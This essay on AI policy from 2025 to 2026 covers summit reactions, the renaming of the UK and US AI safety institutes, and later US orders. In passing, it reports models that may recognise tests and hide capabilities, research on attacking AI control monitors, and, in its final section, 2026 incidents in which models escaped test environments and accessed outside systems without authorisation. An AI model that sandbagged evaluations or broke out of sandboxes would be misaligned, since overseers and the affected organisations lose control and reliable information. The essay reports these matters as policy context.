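Organisations that work on discrimination, surveillance and labour had reason to expect more from Paris than from Bletchley, since France had included many of their subjects. Some did like parts of the summit. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, who run AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, welcomed the Current AI foundation and thought the environmental harm caused by AI had become a lasting political issue. Mike Bracken, a consultant on digital government, thought the new institutions and funding mattered far more than the communiqué. He told Computer Weekly that he judged such events by whether they produced "institutions, money, change and delivery".

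Müller and Spielkamp were unhappy with the summit as a whole. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, they objected to a "bigger-is-better" approach, in which Europe would copy the United States by paying for ever larger models and data centres while loosening its rules. They wanted smaller systems designed for particular social problems. They also refused to support the French government's Coalition for Sustainable AI, because its founding document contained no enforceable obligations, and joined a separate coalition of more than 100 civil society groups.

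Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, the directors of the AI Now Institute, blamed the race between countries, since a government that believes it is in a race has little time to ask what the technology is for. They attended as delegates and supported the idea of public-interest AI, but thought it would fail while a few companies controlled the infrastructure and the route to customers. They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, which is much more than the retraining that officials usually offer. They were also alarmed by the prominence of military AI, which the summit's civilian-only statement did not cover.

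The EFF, an American digital rights group, had examined the programme beforehand and found no panel on discrimination or sustainability in the main programme and many more speakers from industry than from civil society. It also complained that the organisers had failed to distinguish chatbots from the automated systems that governments use to make decisions about people's rights. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the "action" in the summit's name should include dealing with the harms that researchers already knew about, as well as promoting growth. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

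These critics had different attitudes to the earlier safety agenda. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, wanted to build on it. Its director, Gaia Marcus, said that the statement lacked the safety commitments of previous summits and any means of holding companies accountable for harm. UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* reported the institute's warning of a "growing gap" between public expectations of safety and government action. People who had found the British agenda too narrow did not necessarily want governments to abandon it. Connected by Data had helped to organise the 2023 letter that called Bletchley a missed opportunity, but in February 2025 its director, Jeni Tennison, criticised a "race-to-the-bottom" on regulation.

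### Does talk of extinction help or hinder practical work?

MacCarthy's argument assumes that work on extinction risk takes officials' time away from dangers such as cyberattacks. His own examples do not show this. The institutes carried out the tests he praised while both still had "safety" in their names and while loss of control was one of the British institute's four subjects. He did not name a practical danger that either institute had neglected because of work on extinction risk.

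The summit is not good evidence for his view either. The Paris text dropped extreme risk without giving more room to practical risks, and it kept only disinformation from his list of three dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which he treated as the main source of the distraction, had asked governments that week for red lines on weapons and cyberattacks. Campaigners on present harms gained little from the change of subject, and most of the space seems to have gone to investment. France's aims and the change of government in Washington may explain that better than the word "safety" does.

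MacCarthy has a better argument about politics. If people associate a testing institute with predictions of doom, a new government that finds those predictions ridiculous may close it and end its work on biological weapons. A duller name and a narrower purpose might protect the staff and their access to companies' models. Britain renamed its institute within days of the summit, which MacCarthy cited as a sign that practical testing would continue and Richards as a sign that other countries were leaving the safety debate behind.

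His critics thought governments would lose their reason to act. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, compared Paris to a climate summit renamed the "Energy Action Summit", where leaders raise money for fossil fuels and sign a text that never mentions the climate. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because scientists agree far more about climate change than about loss of control. It also goes too far if it implies governments will ignore every AI risk once they stop discussing extinction. The risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen is enough reason to pay for testing, even if officials doubt that AI could escape human control.

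But the two kinds of work are difficult to separate in a laboratory. An institute tests whether a model can help with a weapon by asking it to try and measuring the result. If the model can recognise a test and hide what it knows, the result is unreliable. Research on loss of control included studying whether models deceive their testers, and Anthropic had already reported evidence of deception. A government that cares only about MacCarthy's three dangers therefore still needs some of the research that he associated with science fiction. Practical testing would lose little without the predictions of extinction, but it could suffer badly if research on deceptive models stopped.

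### Wildeford's prediction

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy analyst, thought that people on both sides were reading too much into one week. Many had concluded that concern about AI safety was obsolete and might never return. He pointed out that the prevailing view of AI had been different in each year from 2022 to 2025, and predicted that it would be "quite different" again in 2026. He compared this to Covid, when people first dismissed the threat, then predicted that it would transform society permanently, and were wrong both times.

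His prediction of a "quite different" mood is easy to satisfy, since even less interest in risk would also count. The Covid comparison suggests he expected concern to return partially. He did not expect the summits to bring this about automatically, because India, the next host, seemed close to France in its approach and likely to repeat what he saw as the French mistakes. A fair test is whether governments in 2026 again treated severe AI risks as their responsibility, at a summit or elsewhere.

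Mowshowitz also thought the policy could change, "potentially in quite a hurry", but he was much more pessimistic about how this would happen. He expected governments to act only after a new crisis, and to act badly, because by then they would lack the information and trained staff to do it well.

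## The safety institutes change their names, February to December 2025

Two days after the Paris summit ended, Axios (2025) reported that Britain was about to replace "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute. The government confirmed the change the next day, 14 February. The United States renamed its own institute in June, and in December the international network of such bodies dropped the word too. Vance's speech at the summit came before all three changes but did not necessarily cause them, since a committee of the US Congress had already backed a name without "safety" for an American AI centre in September 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

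### Britain, 14 February

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers also linked the change to economic growth, reasoning that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it.

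Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". Much of this is true, since the 2023 founding plan already included tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

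"Always" is wrong, though, because societal impacts had been one of the institute's four areas of work in 2023. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that it had invited applications for research grants on them. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department dealt with through other programmes. Politico, as quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, found that the institute had also edited its website, changing "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removing references to "unequal outcomes".

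The institute's website changed more than its testing did. In November 2025, Opinio Juris still listed AI's impacts on society and the ability of models to manipulate people among the subjects the institute tested.

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its tasks included finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. Kyle said in Munich that reports of such material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had quadrupled in a year. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess how much frontier models could help with dangerous science.

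Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The government would not discuss the results in public but would share them with allies. He was presumably thinking of China, since he had just praised American companies for taking security seriously and had earlier given DeepSeek as an example of sudden, unpredictable innovation. British ministers had wanted China to take part in the Bletchley summit, and fifteen months later they were still willing to study Chinese models, but as a possible threat.

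### Did Britain drop loss of control?

The press release did not mention loss of control. Meyer, whose article first appeared the evening before the speech, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be working on the potential for "AI running amok".

The speech itself, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, contradicted this. Kyle began in the style of the Paris summit, saying that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but then said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated the warning about the models themselves in his letter to Onwurah and his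 statement to Parliament. Hogarth, quoted in Transformer, also said that the institute took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems".

Kyle, a British minister, used the word "security" for a danger that involves no human enemy. This is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, and broader than what Vance had meant by protection from AI in Paris, where he mentioned only hostile states. Readers can therefore tell little from the label about which risks it covers. Kyle could speak to an American audience about hackers and bioweapons and still include the subject that had made Bletchley controversial.

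The institute's later work is better evidence than what Kyle said. In October 2025 a government spokesperson in the House of Lords named "risks from autonomous systems" as one of its research subjects (Lloyd 2025, *AI Security Institute*). *Reflections on AISI*, a fuller account given in 2026 by the institute's departing chief scientist, describes its research on AI control, which looks for ways to limit the damage a model could do if it were working against its operators. No developer had such defences when the research started, so the institute's staff had to invent some. One team simulated the defences, and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind for their own systems.

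The chief scientist also advised on alignment research and gradually spent more time on catastrophic risks across the institute's teams. The chief scientist wrote as a supporter of the institute, calling it a favourite job and trying to recruit a successor. Still, the essay describes specific projects, not just good intentions, and gives no indication that the new name had ended any of them.

Kyle supported his case with the institute's results. In 2024, models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time. The institute had also got round the safeguards of every model it tested. Kyle said it was "almost certain" that the dangerous capabilities would keep improving. But he promised that testing would not be a "barrier to market access". A company whose model failed would therefore face no formal consequence, just as when the body was called a safety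 institute.

### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the renaming, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. The two sides would explore how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could improve public services and help scientific research. Britain would also use the company's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work, to plan for changes in the workforce. According to Meyer, the announcement mentioned no money, and the government said it would seek similar agreements with other leading companies.

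A new body called the Sovereign AI unit had arranged the deal, and the institute was not a party to it. But the government put both announcements into one press release, and in his statement for it Dario Amodei discussed selling Claude to government agencies and, immediately afterwards, working with the institute on evaluations. The combination suggests that ministers hoped a serious testing body would reassure the public about AI, and that the companies it tested would help the economy grow.

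### The American institute before and after Paris

The American institute was in difficulty before the summit began. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February after a year in the post, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She had reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release. On 7 February, three people familiar with the plans said that no technical staff from the institute would travel to Paris, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025).

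The United States sent none of its AI safety institute's experts to the summit, although it had chaired the first meeting of the network of institutes three months earlier. It sent advisers from the White House science office instead. The administration may not have been singling out the institute, since it had cancelled trips by officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments more generally. CSIS reported rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon lose the word "safety" from its name as well.

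Over the following weeks, it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Transformer noted that the institute had just chosen Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator. Michael Kratsios, who was helping to write Trump's AI policy, had been an executive at Scale, and Transformer doubted that the company would have signed up with a body that was about to close. On 20 February, Fortune (2025) discussed the possibility that layoffs would gut the institute. That would have fit Trump's dislike of Biden's policies, but not the views of his new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised the scientists at NIST, the institute's parent agency, at his confirmation hearing. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk.

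In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The revised research agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of them and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Vance had used that phrase in Paris, but Trump had already used it in his executive order of 23 January. The order also required a review of Biden's AI policy, and the research agreement was an obvious candidate for it. The instructions are good evidence that the administration disliked the language of AI safety, but weak evidence that the summit influenced the change.

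### From "Safety and Leadership" to CAISI

On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, from two sources, that the administration was about to adopt that name. An early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. If the sources were right, officials were still considering a name with "safety" in it more than three months after Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. On 3 June, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nobody in the government publicly explained what had happened to the earlier name.

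The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the official reason. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". This complaint is difficult to connect with anything the institute had done. The institute had only tested models with the companies' consent, and Trump had already revoked the Biden order that placed reporting duties on them. Lutnick also weakened the complaint in his next sentence by promising that CAISI would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

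CAISI would continue to test models under voluntary agreements with companies, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also take on work the old institute had not been known for: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, tracking the adoption of foreign AI, and looking for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that its maker or an intruder could exploit. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

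The table compares what the two governments said about their renamed institutes at the time.

| Subject | UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | US CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Central to the work | Central to the work |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team with the Home Office | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | In Kyle's speech, letter and statement, but not in the press release | Not mentioned |
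| Foreign models | Test models from any country and share results with allies | Assess adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries' regulation | Not mentioned | Oppose it where it burdens American technology |

Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the journalist Garrison Lovely had noticed the missing reference to loss of control. The word "demonstrable" helps to explain the omission. Testers can already demonstrate that a model gives useful advice on hacking, but the worst forms of loss of control concern systems that do not exist yet. But the department did tell CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Learning to detect hidden aims that a Chinese developer put into a model goes some way towards detecting hidden aims that nobody intended. The department therefore assigned CAISI the technical problem,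 though it described the problem only as something that foreigners might cause.

Trump's AI action plan, which his January order had required, followed in July. It directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Within six months of the Paris speech, the administration had renamed the institute and made it part of the president's policy, which probably protected it better than its old name could have.

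The government was also slow to remove the word "safety" elsewhere. The group of outside organisations that had received the March instructions kept the name AI Safety Institute Consortium long after the institute itself had been renamed. NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium only in 2026. It cited the group's "newly expanded goals" of innovation and adoption, and said it needed the change to carry out Trump's action plan (The National, 2026). The delay of over a year after Paris suggests that the administration was not determined to erase the word.

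### The network, December 2025

In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said that its members aimed to "advance AI safety", help governments understand the risks of advanced systems and suggest ways to reduce them. In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

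The British institute announced the network's new name on Monday 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is dated 9 December and says the name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator. The press release uses "safety" only in the old name and never uses "risk". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke instead of trust, which he said the network would make "the foundation of progress".

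None of this explains why faster progress in AI would make "safety" a worse description. A more ordinary reason is that the old name no longer described the network's members. Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes. France was represented by INESIA and the European Union by its AI Office, neither of which had ever been called an AI safety institute in English, and the founding statement had already referred to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Governments were still free to choose the word after Paris. At the end of 2025, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea still had institutes with "safety" in their names, and Australia had announced in November that it would set up one too.

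The network kept the same ten members it had at its launch, including the United States. The German Marshall Fund counted the US decision to stay among the signs that the Trump administration had kept more of the earlier approach than its language suggested. A neutral name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. That would have been a good reason for the other members to accept the name, though none of them gave it in public. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the change as part of a trend.

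The members' technical discussions would have fitted the old network's work. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what they agreed on after San Diego. Testers should decide what they are measuring before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also check how a model performs in different languages, because its safeguards may work in one and fail in another. The old network's first joint test had also dealt with languages and with small differences in method.

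The members also left open the more revealing question of whether a test should begin with a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm in the real world. The doubt is reasonable, since a test of general ability may be worth running without any particular harm in mind. But governments founded the network to understand risks. If its members measure abilities without asking what someone might do with them, ministers may not know how to use even excellent measurements.

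### Was Paris the cause?

The case for a direct link between the summit and the renaming is strongest in Britain, where Kyle made his announcement three days after the summit ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the refusal to sign the Paris statement as the first sign of a new British strategy and the renaming as the next step. Axios connected the new name with Vance's remark about "hand-wringing".

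Kyle's announcement, however, included a joint team with the Home Office, a role for the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and an agreement with Anthropic that came with a statement from its chief executive. Three days is too little time to arrange all this, and Axios already had Kyle's statement on 13 February, so ministers and officials must have prepared most of it before Vance spoke. "AI security" was also an established phrase in Whitehall by then. The government had a Laboratory for AI Security Research by December 2024, and Vallance told the House of Lords on 6 January that AI posed "an increased threat to national security" (Vallance 2025, *Laboratory for AI Security Research*).

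A minister can change a name quickly, so Kyle might have had the new team and the Anthropic deal ready and added the word "security" after hearing the mood in Paris. No public document shows when he chose it. He did not mention the summit in his speech, his letter or his statement to Parliament, but in all three he referred to the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January. This suggests that he saw the renaming as part of a programme for growth, or at least wanted others to see it that way.

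Early preparation does not rule out American influence either. Trump had won the election in November, so British officials had three months to think about how a body with "safety" in its name would look to his administration. Transformer called the renaming mainly Britain "attempting to suck up to Trump". Kyle's assurance about freedom of speech supports this reading. Few people in Britain had accused the institute of policing speech, and its founding plan did not give it that job, but Trump's supporters often suspected AI safety of being a cover for censorship. Vance had spent part of his Paris speech on censorship.

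The delay to Britain's AI safety bill matters more than the institute's new name. On the weekend before the summit, Kyle told The Times that Britain would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory, and that he was confident Trump would not object. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports, citing anonymous Labour sources, that ministers then put off the bill until at least the summer in the hope of pleasing the Trump administration. The sources may have had their own motives, but ministers were evidently considering Washington's reaction both before and after they went to Paris.

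The summit explains even less of the change in the United States. Trump's January order had already demanded the review that led to such changes, and the institute had lost its director before Vance left for Paris. CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation closely resembles what Vance said in his speech, but he was presenting the administration's policy, so the resemblance would be expected if he and Lutnick were both following the president.

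A different name had already been proposed in 2024. The House Science Committee's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) is a draft bill that would have set up a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" within the same part of the Commerce Department. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, proposed it with support from both parties, and the committee passed it on 11 September 2024. The centre's name left out "safety", but its purposes included research on the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists the bill's supporters, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger safety rules. By the autumn of 2024, then, some of the people most worried about AI were prepared to accept a permanent institution without "safety" in its name.

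Transformer argued that the trend had begun before Trump, for a related reason. In 2023, campaigners had pressed governments to treat bias and ethics as part of AI safety, which Transformer thought gave Republicans, who disliked that part, a reason to reject all of it. The word "security" let officials separate bias and ethics from the rest again. This argument fits the British case well but the American one less well, because Lutnick chose "standards and innovation", which does not mention danger.

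Lawfare discussed the causes of a wider change that included a G7 statement on AI and prosperity. It put the Trump administration's influence first, followed by geopolitical competition, pressure from industry and AI's record of success. That order seems right for the institutes too. The new administration changed the American institute for its own reasons. Britain prepared most of its changes in advance, probably with Washington in mind, and may have settled the wording or the date in response to Paris. The network then followed its two most prominent members. Without the summit, the American renaming would very likely still have happened, and the British one probably would have too, though it would perhaps have drawn less attention.

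### Who approved and who objected

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, took the British name change calmly. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said, as quoted in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He argued that a country cannot be secure if its AI is unsafe. His group had supported Obernolte's bill, and in June it welcomed CAISI as the continuation of the American institute's "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

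Transformer was more positive about Britain. It saw "a refocus" on catastrophic and existential risks, because the institute had dropped subjects that competed for its attention, though some people thought the government was abandoning those risks. Transformer's interpretation depends on whether the institute kept working on loss of control, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it did. In *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Jackson (2025) interpreted the same announcement as a move away from caution.

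The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, thought the change did not go nearly far enough. *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, by Bhatti, the think tank's head of digital policy for the UK and EU, called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good ways of using the technology. She accused the government of "doubling down" on narrow risks. Her complaint is evidence that "security" did not mean indifference to risk, because an opponent of the old agenda still recognised it under the new name.

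The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had criticised the Paris statement for lacking safety commitments, was disappointed for the opposite reason. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said the government was "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", UKAuthority reported. He told Meyer that AI systems can amplify social and political biases, that this causes concrete harm, and that it was unclear who would now deal with it. Kyle partly answered this ten days later in a letter naming other programmes in his department. One of these was a competition to develop technical remedies for bias, but that does not replace testing the most powerful models for it.

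Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accepted security as a goal but asked whether the renamed institute would pursue it properly. Companies had recently announced that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use their frontier models. Khlaaf warned that such models are vulnerable to cyberattack and that adversaries could extract sensitive training data. She argued that an institute concerned with national security should therefore examine whether the government's own AI is safe to use, as well as whether criminals and enemies might use AI against the government. She feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would lead to systems being approved before they were ready.

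Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be "insulated from industry partnerships", a fair objection to how Kyle presented the Anthropic agreement. The Sovereign AI unit and the institute had separate tasks, and there is no sign that the deal made any test less strict. But both answered to the same minister, who had promised that the companies would help deliver growth. If the institute had found a serious fault in Claude, publishing it would have embarrassed its own department. Keeping some test results private makes such pressure harder for outsiders to detect.

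The American change drew sharper criticism of the name itself. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that language about AI "is never neutral", and that the government had exchanged long-term risk reduction and public accountability for speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's statement largely supports them on priorities. They are less convincing if they mean that the practical work had changed as much as the language, since CAISI kept the tests for cyberattacks and weapons. By July 2026 the AI Security Institute and CAISI had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability.

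Staffing and budgets are a better guide to a government's intentions than names. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had become interim director of Britain's institute by December 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said this appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. The Trump administration was proposing deep budget cuts across the federal government, including at NIST, in the same weeks that it was choosing a new name for the US institute.

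## What governments said and did about AI risk in 2026

In early February 2026, two weeks before the next summit in the series, Yoshua Bengio's group published its second International AI Safety Report without the support of the United States. Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The decision was mainly symbolic, since the experts' findings do not depend on American approval, but it suggested that the Trump administration still did not want to endorse a document about AI safety a year after Paris. By December, six companies had agreed with the same administration to hire outside auditors to check the safety of their models. Government requirements for companies changed very little over the year, although what governments said about AI risk changed a good deal.

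### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February. Delegations came from more than 100 countries. The organisers arranged the programme under the headings of people, planet and progress, and a large trade exhibition ran alongside it. Of the seven working groups, the one on "safe and trusted AI" was closest to the Bletchley agenda. The others covered subjects such as skills, science, energy and economic growth. Peter Wildeford had predicted after Paris that India would take much the same approach as France, and it mostly did.

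The AI Impact Summit's closing declaration (2026) has a short section on each of the seven subjects, and each section refers to at least one voluntary scheme. For example, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic AI resources, and the Global AI Impact Commons is meant to help countries copy successful uses of AI from each other. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

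The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Many of the same governments had written of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" at Bletchley, and even the Paris statement, which safety researchers had criticised as empty, had a paragraph on "Trust and Safety" and a promise about information. The subject of New Delhi's "safe and trusted" working group became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration. The governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but did not name any of those aspects.

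Officials had settled this wording before the leaders met. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a draft dated 10 February, in which the paragraph on security is identical to the one in the final version.

The most practical item in that part is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. It could help a country without its own institute test a model before using it in hospitals or schools, but no government promised to test anything. Companies also made voluntary commitments, the first of them on data about how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). Such data would help economists, but it has little to do with the severe-risk thresholds that companies had promised in Seoul to set.

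### Why the US and UK signed this time

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia and Iran. The copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations.

The United States could sign the New Delhi declaration without changing its position. In Paris, American officials had reportedly disliked the references to governance through international bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the United Nations or use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "sustainable". It treats energy as a question of efficiency, and its signatories promised to respect "national sovereignty".

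The British signature is harder to reconcile with what ministers had said a year earlier. They said they had refused to sign in Paris because the text offered too little on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text does not contain the word "governance" or mention national security, so both objections apply even more strongly to it. The simplest explanation for both decisions is that Britain did what the United States did, though the government may instead have decided that refusing twice in a row would look bad, or that it did not want to offend India. This evidence is circumstantial, but it adds to the case that Britain's stated objections were not the whole reason for its refusal in Paris.

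### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. He began *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) with Vance's attempt in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He called it "clearly a positive development" that the summits' focus had moved from safety to action to impact. But he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic, because too many international forums, such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

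Kratsios then said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This went further than Vance, who had asked in Paris for "international regulatory regimes" that would encourage the technology. Kratsios wanted each country to make its own rules, preferably for particular industries and uses. Signing a declaration that called for international cooperation was consistent with that position because the declaration contained no rules.

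Kratsios argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" made AI less competitive, protected the companies already in the lead and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. Vance had made the first two points. The first is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's own figures, which show no sign that two years of government concern about safety had discouraged investors. He said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about as much as a forecast Vance cited in Paris had expected the whole world to spend in 2028.

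The point about developing countries was new and has some merit. A government with few engineers and officials cannot run an elaborate approval system, and if it copies rules written for richer countries, its people may get useful products later. But such a government would also struggle to find faults in a foreign model by itself, so it gains more than a rich country does when someone else tests the model and shares the results.

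He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had "abandoned and left unrealized" out of fear. The comparison can also support caution, because public confidence in nuclear power fell sharply after serious accidents, and an industry that wants to grow has good reason to prevent them. Kratsios came close to accepting this when he named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States. He said that policies to protect the public interest, including regulatory ones, were "necessary to earn the public's trust", and mentioned children, workers and intellectual property. Ursula von der Leyen had made much the same argument about trust in Paris, in reply to Vance.

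Kratsios spent most of the speech promoting American chips, data centres and models to other countries. He offered government loans to pay for them and volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps to help install them. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The standards were meant to make agents secure and "give the public confidence".

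### Hacking and the order of June 2026

Events in April gave governments a more specific danger to respond to. Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They were given access to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The model was also the first to defeat a small, weakly defended test network at Britain's AI Security Institute. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although the gain in finding them was less clear.

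When a developer considered its own model too dangerous to sell freely, the Trump administration could respond without contradicting its earlier statements. Howard Lutnick had already told the renamed American institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, and the model fit that description.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. The order set up a voluntary system for government review of the most capable models before their release, as well as a cybersecurity clearinghouse. It also requires federal agencies to give priority to the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian government systems, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that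 Trump signed the order without a livestream or public ceremony.

The new order only asked AI developers for their cooperation, whereas Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, had placed duties on them. PPC Land therefore went too far in calling this a "full circle". Testing before release was not new, because the American institute had already arranged it with two companies. The change was that the president himself now endorsed government review of frontier models, after his administration had arrived in Paris with no visible policy on the subject.

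The June order was binding only on the government. It required agencies to improve their own defences, but companies could still release models without a review. The timing suggests that Mythos made the order more urgent, though officials in both parties had worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks since before Bletchley.

### When the models did the hacking, September 2026

Up to this point, the administration had mostly talked about people who might use AI to attack computers. Over the summer it became clear that models could also break into systems without anyone's permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also reported models that went beyond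 the limits of their tests.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called this the most alarming series of AI safety failures yet. He also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Vance warned about cyber risk that September but dismissed the idea of a "Skynet" outcome, a reference to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The only technical danger he had mentioned in Paris was what hostile states might do with AI. He had raised the possible collapse of cybersecurity in an interview in Rome in May 2025, and by September this less prominent worry had become part of his public message.

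The Skynet comparison is less useful as an argument about loss of control. Skynet decides to make war on people, while the incidents of 2026 involved software entering computers without permission. A person can find Skynet ridiculous and still want to know why the developers failed to keep their models inside a test. These incidents also make it difficult to separate cyber risk, which Vance took seriously, from loss of control, which he did not, because a model breaking into a system against its developers' wishes is an example of both.

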